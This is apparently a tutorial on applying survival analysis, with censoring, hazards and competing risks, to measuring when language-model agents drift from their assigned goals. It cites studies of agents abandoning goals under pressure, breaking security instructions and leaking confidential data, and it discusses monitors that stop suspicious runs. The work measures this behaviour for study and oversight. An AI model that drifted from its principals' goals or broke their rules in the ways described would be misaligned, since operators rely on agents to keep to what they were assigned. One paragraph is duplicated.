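# Survival analysis with censoring and competing risks for language-model agent runs

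## What is time to drift, and why measure it?

Time to drift is the number of steps a language-model agent works on a task before it first departs from its assigned goal. Researchers can measure it with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen when observation of some cases ends first. For example, a medical trial might follow patients for five years to learn how long they live. Some are still alive when the trial closes and others move away, so the statistician knows only that these patients lived at least as long as the trial followed them. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, warn that leaving out such incomplete records can bias the results. Tests of agents also produce incomplete records, because they usually stop after a fixed amount of work, whether or not the agent has drifted.

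An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and the surrounding software carries them out and returns the results. A step is one cycle of receiving input and acting. A run, also called a trajectory, is one execution of an agent on one task. The budget is the number of steps or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) after which the evaluation stops a run. Runs can now be very long. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) had agents build browser games from an empty folder. The runs averaged about 1,000 calls to the model, and the longest took 14,407.

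Goal drift is an agent's departure, during a run, from the goal it started with. In a simulation from *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), an agent manages the portfolio of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the model's input, sets the goal of minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step is one trading quarter, in which the agent sees new prices and buys or sells. It also receives news of competitors' higher returns and emails from stakeholders who want more profit, but no message orders it to change its goal. Suppose the agent buys low-emission stocks for nineteen quarters and in the twentieth starts buying for profit. The time to drift is the first step at which the run meets the stated definition of drift, so here it is 20.

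### What a final rate leaves out

The simplest way to report drift, counting the runs that have drifted by the end, leaves out when they drifted. Suppose two agents have a budget of 100 steps and each drifts in half of its runs, the first always at step 5 and the second always at step 95. Both have a drift rate of 50%, but an operator would have to handle them differently. Cutting the budget to 90 steps would prevent the second agent's drift but not the first's. A reviewer who checked at step 10 would catch every bad run of the first agent, but the second agent's runs would not have drifted yet. The first agent's drifted runs also contain far more work toward the wrong goal, about 95 steps each.

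An average drift score has a similar weakness. Arike and colleagues compare the share of the budget that goes into stocks matching the goal with the same share in an undisturbed baseline run, and average the gap over 20 random seeds. If there were 30 quarters with equal budgets and the baseline never strayed, a mean score of 0.2 could arise in at least three ways. Every run could put a fifth of its money into the wrong stocks from the first quarter on, every run could follow the goal for 24 quarters and buy purely for profit in the last six, or four of the 20 runs could buy purely for profit throughout while the other 16 never do. Arike and colleagues also plot the score over the course of the simulation, which would expose the late switch, but the first and third cases would still give the same flat line because the plot averages over runs. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026)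 makes the related criticism that an aggregate score cannot distinguish an agent that has lost its goal altogether from one that still has the goal but has lost track of which object it concerns.

Experiments show that the timing of drift varies in ways a single figure would miss. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), agents had 20 chances to take a small reward at once or hold out for a larger one. About 17% of more than 84,000 runs ended with the small reward, and over a third of those ended at the first step. Drift came later in one setting of *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 mini was instructed to skip a security check to save time, while the code contained comments in favor of security. The model obeyed at first, but by the ninth of twelve requests it was breaking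 the instruction in all ten runs.

The first failure matters because agents often do not recover from it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These figures count mistakes of every kind, so they do not measure goal drift specifically, but they suggest that the timing of the first mistake helps predict how the rest of the run will go.

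### The survival function and the hazard

Survival analysis describes timing with two linked quantities. Call the drift time of a run T, and suppose for the moment that nothing except drift can end a run early. The survival function is the probability that drift has not happened by step t:

S(t) = Pr(T > t)

It equals 1 before the first step, and from there it can only fall or stay level. The hazard is the probability of drift at a step, given that the run has reached that step without it:

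h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

*Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for medical researchers, explains that survival is about the event not having occurred, while the hazard is about its occurring. The hazard at a given step is calculated only among runs that have not already drifted. If 50 out of 100 runs have drifted before step 40 and five more drift at step 40, the hazard at that step is 5/50, or 10%, although only 5% of all runs drifted there.

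The survival function follows from the hazards by multiplication. To get past step 3 without drifting, a run has to get past step 1, then past step 2, then past step 3. With hazards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the chance of doing so is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. In general,

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

that is, the product of (1 − h(u)) for every step u up to t. The formula does not require the steps to be independent of one another, because each factor already takes for granted that the run came through the earlier ones. Working backwards, h(t) = 1 − S(t)/S(t − 1), so either quantity determines the other.

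Textbooks often define the hazard in continuous time, where it is a rate and can be greater than 1. Suresh and colleagues point out that in discrete time it is a conditional probability between 0 and 1. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* recommends discrete-time methods especially for events that are discrete by nature, and an agent's steps are discrete.

Of the two agents from before, the first has a hazard of 0.5 at step 5 and the second has a hazard of 0.5 at step 95, with zero hazard at every other step. Both have S(100) = 0.5, but S(50) is 0.5 for the first agent and 1 for the second. A third agent, with a constant hazard of about 0.7% at every step, would also have S(100) = 0.5, with S(50) = 0.71. If its hazard stayed the same, doubling the budget to 200 steps would leave only a quarter of its runs free of drift. Nobody could forecast that from the final rate of 50%, because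 all three agents share it. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) makes the same point about safety tests in general, that a rate at one budget cannot be read as a hazard per attempt.

The absence of drift in short runs is weak evidence that an agent won't drift in long ones. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the trading simulation, with ten runs per experiment, and found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any but the oldest, GPT-4o-mini. (Many of them did drift when they took over a run in which a weaker agent had already drifted.) But an agent with a constant hazard of one in a thousand per step would get through ten 30-step runs without drifting about 74% of the time, since 0.999 to the power 300 is 0.74. The same agent would drift in 63% of 1,000-step runs.

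Bai and colleagues studied long runs and concluded that no configuration drifts. They sampled operations from each quarter of a run and had a language model judge whether each one still served the task; between 96% and 100% did. On the largest tasks, the only visible dip came early: for the model Kimi K3, the share was 84.5% in the first quarter of the run and at least 94% in every later quarter. Most of that model's shortfall over whole runs came from breaking working rules, such as starting to code when asked only to plan, and little of it from forgetting what to build. This is good evidence that drift is uncommon in ordinary building work, where nothing in the task pushes against the goal. However, these figures are shares of operations, not of runs. A figure of 96% could reflect a few runs that went badly off course or a brief lapse in nearly all of them, and the two cases would have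 very different survival curves.

### Ten runs

So far we have assumed that drift is the only thing that can happen to a run. In practice, a run on an open-ended task can end in three ways.

Time to drift ends when the agent first departs from its goal, even if the software keeps running or the agent later returns to that goal.

A run can also end in breakdown without drift, when the agent crashes, loops endlessly, or can no longer act coherently. *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, has typical examples from an earlier generation of models. For instance, an agent would wrongly believe that an order had arrived, then get stuck in a loop or abandon the job. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses "meltdown" for the point at which behavior that was wrong but coherent turns into looping, self-contradiction and invented tool outputs. According to *The Horizon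 Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, runs rarely recover from such loops. Breakdown needs its own category because an agent in this state is no longer pursuing any goal, even a rival one.

The last possible ending is a cut-off, in which the budget runs out while the agent is still working toward its goal. Cut-offs can be by far the most common ending. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how 660 unsuccessful runs on long command-line tasks ended. The 90-minute limit stopped 518 of them (79%) while the agent was still working. The agent quit in another 19%, and errors in the test software accounted for the last 3%. Statisticians call a run that was cut off "censored", meaning that any drift would have come after the last observed step. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) treats a conversation as censored if the model is still answering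 correctly after the eighth and last challenge.

If an agent can finish its task, a run can also end in completion. For simplicity, the example in the following sections leaves this ending out. It uses the fund manager again, whose job has no natural end. Each run has a budget of 100 steps and a token cap, which a wordy run can hit sooner. The ten runs in the table are fictional, and their numbers are round so that readers can check every calculation by hand.

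| Run | Last step counted | What happened | Type of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | The program crashed | Breakdown |
| B | 20 | The agent began buying for profit | Drift |
| C | 30 | The agent fell into an endless loop | Breakdown |
| D | 40 | The agent began buying for profit | Drift |
| E | 50 | The run hit its token cap | Cut-off |
| F | 60 | The agent began buying for profit | Drift |
| G | 70 | The agent could no longer act coherently | Breakdown |
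| H | 80 | The agent began buying for profit | Drift |
| I | 100 | The run reached the step budget | Cut-off |
| J | 100 | The run reached the step budget | Cut-off |

The same ten runs can give several different answers for the share that drift by step 100, depending on how the analyst treats four of them. Runs I and J clearly did not drift by then. Run E was still on its goal at step 50, but it might have drifted at any step after that, or never. Runs A, C and G are harder to classify because each crashed or collapsed, leaving no working agent that could drift.

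## When has an agent drifted, and on what clock?

The table of ten runs gives run B a drift time of 20. That number isn't in the log of trades, so an analyst has to derive it by choosing where the clock starts, what it counts, and which behavior counts as drift. In *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies*, Andersen, Pohar Perme and colleagues (2020) advise medical researchers to settle these questions before they estimate anything. They say the starting point should be unambiguous and comparable between individuals, and the time of the event should be clearly defined. Studies of agents have made these choices in different ways, and a different choice can change a drift time by many steps or mean that the run no longer counts as having drifted.

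### From a drift score to a drift time

In the trading simulation, Arike and colleagues put four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) under pressure for 30 quarters, with 20 random seeds. Let φ_b be the share of all available money that goes into goal-aligned stocks over the whole of an undisturbed baseline run, and φ_e the same share under pressure. The drift score is

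GD = φ_b − φ_e,

or zero if the agent under pressure does better than the baseline. Shares of 80% and 60% give a score of 0.2. With a prompt that merely stated the goal, the final scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. They ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the pressure was environmental. A more insistent prompt lowered them sharply.

Both shares add up money from the first quarter on, so the score rises late, and the delay is longer for runs that drift later. Suppose the quarterly budgets are equal and the baseline never buys the wrong stocks. If an agent starts buying the wrong stocks in quarter 6, its score passes 0.2 in quarter 7, when two of its seven quarters are bad. If it starts in quarter 21, its score reaches 0.2 only in quarter 25. In general, after m good quarters, the score cannot reach 0.2 before quarter 1.25m. Good quarters after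 a drift also lower the score, so an earlier drift can become hard to see. An agent that buys the wrong stocks for the first five quarters and the right ones afterwards has a score of 1 in quarter 5 but only 0.17 in quarter 30.

A drift time requires the gap at each step. Let g(t) be the baseline agent's goal-aligned share in quarter t alone, minus the share of the agent under pressure in the same quarter. One possible rule is that drift happens at the first step t where the gap has been at least 0.2 for two steps running:

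g(t − 1) ≥ 0.2 and g(t) ≥ 0.2.

Under this rule, the two agents above drift in quarters 7 and 22. Each drift comes one quarter after the agent changed course, so the delay no longer depends on how long the agent had behaved well.

The rule must also handle quarters without a reading. In about one quarter in five, the simulated management announces that no investments are available, so the agent cannot buy anything. Menon and colleagues, who used the same simulation with a different score, carry the last value forward through these quarters. Under a rule that requires two bad quarters in a row, one bad quarter followed by a quarter without investments would then count as drift. It is safer to skip the quarters without investments and require two consecutive bad quarters among the rest.

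### Threshold and persistence

The figure of 0.2 and the requirement of two steps are both arbitrary, and they matter a good deal. Here are the gaps in twelve trading quarters of a fictional run:

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Nine reasonable rules give this one run drift times from 3 to 12:

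| Threshold | One step is enough | Two steps running | Three steps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

If the budget had been nine quarters, five of the rules would have recorded a drift and the other four a cut-off.

The threshold and the step budget also determine whether drift is recorded when real scores rise slowly. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) tracked how far simulated agent systems had deviated from the behavior originally approved, over 1,000 steps in each of three scenarios. The deviation score first passed 0.20 at steps 794, 336 and 802. Two of the runs finished at about 0.23, so they would have had no event with a threshold of 0.25. If the runs had stopped at 300 steps, none would have had an event even with the 0.20 threshold.

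A persistence requirement filters out brief lapses, but it does not guarantee that the change will last. Neurologists have the same difficulty deciding when a patient with multiple sclerosis has had a lasting decline. *Assessment of Definitions of Sustained Disease Progression in Relapsing-Remitting Multiple Sclerosis* compared several rules based on a standard disability scale. Patients identified by stricter rules were more likely to stay at the worse level, but under every rule fewer than 51% did so for the rest of the follow-up.

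An event that needs confirmation should be dated to when it is confirmed. Andersen and colleagues give the example of researchers who require two diagnoses of diabetes at least 30 days apart and then backdate the disease to the first. They call this an error because the event then depends on the future. Suppose two agent runs each have their first bad quarter at step 12. One continues, has another bad quarter, and receives a backdated drift time of 12. The other hits its token cap at step 12 and counts as free of drift. The runs looked identical at step 12, and they are recorded differently only because of what happened afterwards. Backdating also means that no run can drift at the last step of its budget, however badly it behaves there.

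The rule also has to state which behavior it covers. In a variant of the simulation, Arike and colleagues told agents to pursue profit for a while and then switch to cutting emissions. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks, but the longer the profit phase had lasted, the more of its old high-emission stocks it failed to sell. It had therefore drifted if the rule covers holdings, but hardly at all if the rule covers only purchases. Judging the agent by its holdings is fair here because the prompt told it to sell, but would be unfair if the prompt had mentioned only new purchases.

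In coding tasks, the rule can be a simple text search. One set of instructions from Saebo and colleagues requires every call in a data pipeline to leave the records un-anonymized, and a call that switches anonymization on counts as a violation. If the agent refuses a request, they mark that step as neither compliance nor violation. That is reasonable for a violation rate, but a survival analyst must also decide whether a refusing run stays in the risk set, and the refusal could itself be a departure from the goal.

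When a language model judges which steps count as drift, its errors shift the drift times. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, built runs with a known onset by inserting a deviating instruction at a chosen step. A model asked to find the onset named the exact step in 63% of cases and came within one step in 84%, in a corpus where runs averaged only about eight steps. Locating a step is harder in longer records. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked models which step had caused a task to fail. Claude Opus 5 was right for 51% of transcripts averaging 9 steps and 36% of transcripts averaging 29.

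### Where the clock starts

For an agent that works alone from a fresh prompt, the clock can start when the agent receives its goal. Choosing a starting point is harder when one agent takes over from another. Menon and colleagues took a 30-quarter transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted away from maximizing profit and had newer models continue it for ten quarters. These models had hardly drifted when they started fresh. After taking over, however, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in the direction GPT-4o-mini had taken, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

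If the clock starts at quarter 1 of this transcript, the drift happened before the newer model did anything. If it starts at the takeover, a rule based on holdings would flag drift almost at once in every model, because they all inherit a portfolio of the wrong stocks. An analyst can sensibly time the return to the goal instead, starting the clock at quarter 31. Inherited drift also makes a long drift time from a fresh prompt less useful to an operator whose agents pick up each other's work. The amount inherited depends on the task. In a task where the agents ordered a queue of emergency-room patients, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable amount of drift after taking over partway through a run under pressure.

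All ten runs of each model continued the same transcript, so they show how much the outcome varies after one particular handover but not how much it would vary across handovers. The goal-switching runs of Arike and colleagues have the same limitation, since all 20 runs for each model and phase length start from a single recorded profit phase.

Other runs are observed only after they have passed an earlier phase. Arike and colleagues scored the ten quarters after the switch and regenerated the profit phase whenever an agent ended it with less than 95% of its portfolio in profit stocks. Li and colleagues kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, because they were studying whether it later abandoned that answer. Both designs are sound if the clock starts when the selection ends and the conclusions cover only the runs that were selected.

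Counting a warm-up phase as time at risk overstates survival if the data include only runs that got through it without drifting. Suppose 100 runs start, 40 drift during a 20-step warm-up, and the evaluator keeps the other 60. Six of these drift between steps 21 and 50. An analyst who counts all 60 as at risk from step 1 gets S(50) = 54/60 = 0.9. But only 54 of the original 100 runs lasted that long, so S(50) is 0.54. The 60 runs could not have drifted during the warm-up, because runs that did were excluded from the data. Epidemiologists call this error immortal time bias.

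The remedy is delayed entry, in which a run that comes under observation after step v joins the risk set at step v + 1. The 60 runs then give S(50)/S(20) = 0.54/0.60 = 0.9, the correct chance that a run that has already reached step 20 will reach step 50 without drift. Estimating S(50) itself would require some runs observed from the start.

Delayed entry also handles the case where an operator switches on monitoring at step 400 of a run. *Modelling time to event with observations made at arbitrary times* (2011) argues that when a medical study counts time from a patient's first observation, the starting point is somewhat arbitrary if nothing that affects the risk happened at that moment, and age is a better clock. For an agent, the counterpart of age is the number of steps since it received its goal.

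Andersen and colleagues insist that a run must meet any inclusion criteria by the time it enters the study. Keeping only the runs that later finished their task, for instance, would select them by something nobody knew at step 1, and drift may well have affected which ones finished.

### Drift between two checks

Checking every step can be expensive, so evaluators may look only now and then. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, examined persona drift, a change in how a model talks about itself, at eight points of a long coding session: steps 1, 5, 25, 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 1,500. They compared the model's answers with those it gave after meaningless filler of the same length, scored both on a scale from 0 to 3, and treated a gap of 0.30 as drift. Persona drift is not goal drift, but the four models they tested this way show every form that incomplete timing can take:

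| Model | First check with drift | What the checks reveal about the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Step 1 | At or before step 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Step 5 | After step 1, by step 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Step 25 | After step 5, by step 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | After step 1,500, if ever |

The two middle cases are interval-censored, which means the event happened between two observations. Each gap is an average over 25 prompts, so each onset describes a model in one session, not a separate run. An earlier pilot with a fifth as many responses put Haiku's onset at step 1, but the larger sample did not, so noise in a single check can move an onset across an interval.

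Treating the step at which drift is discovered as the step at which it began makes every agent seem to last longer than it did. If checks happen every k steps and drift is equally likely to begin at any step between them, discovery lags onset by an average of (k − 1)/2 steps. That is 2 steps for a check every 5 steps and 24.5 for a check every 50, and the difference can reverse a comparison between two agents checked on different schedules.

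The better course is to keep both ends of the interval. If the last clean check came at step L and the first bad one at step R, the probability of that observation is

Pr(L < T ≤ R) = S(L) − S(R).

If a run's last good check is at L and its first bad check is at R, the probability of that observation is S(L) − S(R), where S is the survival function. For Sonnet 4.6 it is S(5) − S(25). If the first check is already bad, L is 0 and the probability is 1 − S(R). If no check is ever bad, the probability is S(L). An analyst can then choose the survival function that makes the whole set of observations most probable. If every run follows the same schedule, it is simpler to treat each interval between checks as one long step and estimate the hazard per interval.

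All this assumes that an agent, once off its goal, stays off it until the next check. An agent that strays at step 30 and returns by step 80 can pass the checks at steps 25 and 100 even though it drifted between them.

### Drift that reverses

Agents do sometimes return. Menon and colleagues designed their score to allow for this by looking at where the money is at each step, without adding up the past. With A the amount in goal-aligned stocks, M the amount in the opposing stocks and B the total budget, the score is

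GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/B.

The drift score is 0 when an agent is fully invested in the right stocks and 1 when it is fully invested in the wrong ones. The score can return to 0 after a lapse.

In a first-event analysis, a run leaves the risk set when it first drifts, even if the agent later returns to its task. S(t) is the probability that a run has never drifted by step t. This is the right quantity if a single drift does lasting damage, or if an operator would stop the agent at once. A multi-state analysis continues to follow the run after it drifts and estimates the probability that the run is in each state at each step.

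The share of runs that have ever drifted can be very different from the share that are off their goal at a given step. Suppose an agent on its goal has a 2% chance of leaving it at each step, and an agent off its goal has a 10% chance of returning. By step 100, about 87% of runs have drifted at least once, since 0.98 to the power 100 is 0.13. Yet only about one run in six is off its goal at that step, because most of the runs that drifted have returned.

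Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, built a multi-state model of agents that gradually come to break safety rules, for example by reading confidential data and later emailing it out. They sort each step into one of five states according to the data the agent has seen, the tools it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Their model is a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to another state depends only on the present one. From 285 runs they estimated these probabilities for a single step:

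| From | To safe | To mild | To elevated | To critical | To violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Violated" is an absorbing state, one that a run never leaves, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. Starting from the mild state, an agent can reach it within two steps by going there directly (0.13), staying mild and then going (0.74 × 0.13), or passing through the elevated state (0.13 × 0.07). The total probability is about 0.24. For longer horizons, the same calculation can be done by treating the table as a matrix and multiplying it by itself repeatedly. Dhodapkar and Pishori report a probability of 46% for five steps.

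In this chain, every run ends in a violation if it goes on long enough, because every state has a route to "violated" and there is no state for finishing the task. Adding "finished" as another absorbing state would bring the eventual probability of a violation below 1. The chain also has no way back to a safer state, which suits data leaks but not goal drift. A model of goal drift would need a positive probability of moving from "off goal" to "on goal", and an absorbing state for breakdown.

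The Markov assumption is also only approximate. A statistical test rejected it, and using the last three states instead of one raised the accuracy of predicting the next state from 75% to 84%. When different kinds of task were mixed, the mild state looked more dangerous over five steps than the critical one (46% against 30%). This happened because mild states came disproportionately from research and communication tasks, all of which ended in violations, while critical states were spread over every kind of task. Within a single kind of task, the critical state was more dangerous, as expected.

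### Steps, tokens or hours

A step is the most convenient unit because the agent acts once per step and the event rule applies to actions. But the size of a step varies between studies, so the same number of steps can represent very different amounts of work. For Arike and colleagues, a step is a whole trading quarter, which can take several tool calls. For Li and colleagues, it is one round of conversation.

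Tokens measure how much text the agent has processed, and the number per step varies. A 64-quarter profit phase took GPT-4o mini about 70,000 tokens and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 115,000. Longer phases also used more tokens per quarter, averaging about 1,150 in the 16-quarter phases and about 1,420 in the 64-quarter ones. So the choice of unit can change which agent looks better. If one agent uses 2,000 tokens per step and drifts at step 40, and another uses 1,000 and drifts at step 50, the second lasts longer in steps but the first lasts longer in tokens (80,000 against 50,000).

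Some evidence suggests that drift depends more on the number of steps an agent has taken than on the amount of text. Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of equal token length that repeated one token. With one exception, drift was much lower than after a real profit phase. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text, drift rose with the number of replies. These results suggest that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behavior. However, most of the correlations between drift and the number of replies were not statistically significant, and all four models are from 2024.

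Wall-clock time helps an operator decide how often a person should check on an agent. It is a poor basis for comparing models, because a slow server or a long software build can double it without changing what the agent does. Studies of whether agents succeed often use human task time, the time a skilled person would need for the same task, but it describes the whole task and cannot show when in a run the agent drifted.

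## How should runs cut off by a step or token budget be counted?

A run that reaches its 50-step budget without drifting is right-censored, meaning that its drift time is unknown but later than the last observation. Counting it as a run that never drifts overstates how steady the agent is, and counting it as a drift at step 50 understates it. Leaving the run out is also a mistake because it discards 50 steps in which the agent kept to its goal.

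### What a cut-off run contributes

Survival analysis judges a model by its likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data actually observed. A run that drifts at step t contributes the probability of reaching that step and then drifting, h(t) × S(t − 1). A run cut off at step C contributes

Pr(T > C) = S(C),

the probability of lasting past the cut-off. In the table of ten runs, run B contributes h(20) × S(19), run E contributes S(50), and runs I and J contribute S(100) each. If the runs are independent, the analyst multiplies their contributions together.

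Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, apply the same rule to answers to mathematics problems, measuring time in output tokens. They asked Qwen3-8B for the least odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1. One response gave the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens, and another gave a wrong answer, 353, after 3,032. A third was still testing 43 when it hit the 4,096-token limit. It contributes only S(4,096), because it could have gone on to either a right or a wrong answer. Across ten model configurations, the stronger models' failures were more often unfinished responses, while the weaker models' failures were mostly wrong answers. Counting every unfinished response as wrong would hide that difference.

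The arithmetic is simplest when the hazard has the same value p at every step. A run that drifts at step t then contributes p(1 − p)^(t − 1), and a run cut off at step C contributes (1 − p)^C. If d runs drift and all the runs together last N steps, the likelihood is p^d × (1 − p)^(N − d). This is largest when

p = d/N,

which is the number of drift events divided by the total number of steps observed. Suppose the true hazard is 0.01 and an evaluator makes 1,000 runs with each of two budgets. On average, the results would be:

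| | 50-step budget | 200-step budget |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that drift | 395 | 866 |
| Average drift step among those runs | 23 | 69 |
| Total steps observed | 39,500 | 86,600 |
| Drift events per step | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The same agent has a drift rate of 39% with the short budget and 87% with the long one. Its true mean drift time is 1/0.01, or 100 steps. With the short budget, the runs that drift do so after 23 steps on average, because a run that would have drifted at step 90 stops before it can. Dividing drift events by total steps, including those from cut-off runs, recovers the hazard of 0.01 in both cases. If the evaluator left out the cut-off runs, the short budget would give 395 drifts in about 9,250 steps, a hazard of 0.043.

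Runs capped at 50 steps provide no evidence about the hazard after step 50, so the mean of 100 steps is an extrapolation. It is correct here only because the hazard stays constant.

### When the reason for stopping matters

Using S(C) for a cut-off run assumes that the runs still under observation are typical of all runs that have not yet drifted. If C is now the last step at which the evaluator would observe a given run, the assumption is

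Pr(T = t | T ≥ t, C ≥ t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t).

Censoring that breaks this rule is called informative. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, state two related assumptions for agents that either succeed or fail at a task. First, for a given task, the step at which the evaluator stops a run must be independent of the step at which its outcome would have been settled. Second, once we know everything that happened up to the stop, knowing that the run was stopped must not help predict its eventual outcome. For drift, the outcome would be whether and when the agent leaves its goal.

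**A fixed step cap** meets the assumption because every run has the same limit, whatever the agent does. Bogdanov and colleagues censor at step 20 every run in which the agent has not yet taken the small reward. The assumption can fail if an analyst pools tasks with different caps. Raghu and colleagues set budgets of 7, 16, 30 and 50 steps on four benchmarks, according to difficulty. If these were pooled, all data after step 30 would come from the benchmark with the 50-step budget, so the later part of the curve would describe different tasks from the earlier part. Analyzing each benchmark separately avoids this.

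A token cap stops some runs after far fewer steps than others, because token use varies widely between runs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found heavy-tailed token use among coding agents. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, cite it for the finding that token use can vary thirtyfold between runs of the same task. The cap biases the results if runs that use more tokens per step are also more likely to drift.

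Suppose half the runs use 500 tokens per step and have a drift hazard of 0.005 per step, while the other half use 2,000 tokens per step and have a hazard of 0.02. A cap of 100,000 tokens stops the terse runs at step 200 and the wordy ones at step 50. The data are complete up to step 50 and give S(50) = 57%. After that only terse runs remain, so the estimate of S(200) is 0.57 × 0.995^150, or 27%, while the true value, averaged over both kinds of run, is 19%.

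One remedy is to measure time in tokens instead of steps. Every run then has the same limit, and the probability of getting through 100,000 tokens without drift is about 37% for both kinds of run. This result is correct, but it doesn't give the probability of getting through a given number of steps without drift. An analyst who needs that probability can end the curve at step 50, before the cap has cut off any runs.

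Even when time is measured in tokens, the cut-off may depend on the length of the next step. The software that Nabi and colleagues used blocked a call if it might exceed the cap and discarded the result of any response that overran, so the missing last step tends to be a long one. This hardly matters in a run of hundreds of steps, but it could matter under their tightest caps, which allowed only about one attempt at the task.

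A monitor that stops suspicious runs breaks the assumption by design. Suppose 100 runs are still pursuing their goal just before step 40. Twenty show warning signs and have a 50% chance of drifting at that step, while the other 80 have a 5% chance. Without a monitor, 14 would drift on average, a hazard of 14%. If a monitor stops 16 of the 20 suspicious runs before that step, 84 runs remain. On average, two suspicious runs and four ordinary ones then drift, so the hazard appears to be about 7%.

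Whether that is a problem depends on what is being estimated. Bouke treats a stop by a monitor as a competing risk, which suits an operator who wants to know how often agents drift with the monitor on. A developer who wants to know how often the agent would drift without a monitor can't learn that from this analysis, and treating the stopped runs as ordinary censored runs would make the agent look twice as safe as it is. A monitor that observes runs without stopping them causes no censoring.

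A user may stop a run for many reasons, such as having what they wanted, losing patience, or seeing the agent go wrong. Only the last is a direct response to drift, but users may also lose patience more often when a run is going badly. Logs seldom record the reason, so user stops are usually harder to correct for than stops by a monitor whose rule is known.

### Weights and bounds

If the causes of stopping were recorded, inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting can correct for them. The analyst estimates G, the probability that a run with a given history is still under observation, and counts each observed run 1/G times. In the monitor example, a suspicious run had a 4 in 20 chance of continuing, so each of the four that continued counts five times. The weighted number of drifts is 2 × 5 + 4 = 14, out of 4 × 5 + 80 = 100 runs, which gives the correct hazard of 14%.

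The method requires a record of everything that affects both stopping and drift. If the monitor also reacted to something absent from the logs, the weights would be wrong. The method also requires that every kind of run have some chance of continuing. If the monitor had stopped all 20 suspicious runs, none would be left to represent that group. The token-cap example has the same problem when time is measured in steps, because no wordy run gets past step 50.

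An evaluator can secure that chance in advance by letting a random share of flagged runs continue in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment where they can do no harm. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, suggest this for runs that an organization's employees stop early. Because the organization picks the runs at random, it knows each run's probability of being continued and does not have to estimate it. However, a continued run lacks any guidance the employee would have given next, so it shows only what the agent would have done alone.

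Without weights, the analyst can still calculate best and worst cases. If d of n runs drifted by step t and c others stopped before t for reasons that might be informative, the share that would have drifted by t lies between

d/n and (d + c)/n.

In the monitor example, six runs drifted and 16 were stopped, so the share that drifts is between 6% and 22%. This range requires no assumption about the stopped runs, and it includes the true 14%. In the table of ten runs, only run E stopped early because of a limit, so four or five of the ten would have drifted by step 100 if we count the breakdowns as not drifting. When most runs stop early, the bounds are too wide to be useful. With the 50-step budget and the constant hazard of 0.01, the share drifting by step 200 could be anywhere from 39% to 100%.

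### Shopping runs that never finished

Raghu and colleagues show how much the treatment of stopped runs can matter in practice. They had the model Gemma 4 31B work on question-answering, customer-service and online-shopping tasks, and state at every step its probability of eventual success. The runs ended as follows:

| Benchmark | Step budget | Runs | Result known | Hit the budget | Other endings |
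|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 7 | 2,000 | 1,529 | 458 | 13 |
| StrategyQA | 16 | 2,290 | 2,229 | 59 | 2 |
| WebShop | 30 | 500 | 163 | 145 | 192 |
| Tau2-Bench | 50 | 278 | 201 | 1 | 76 |

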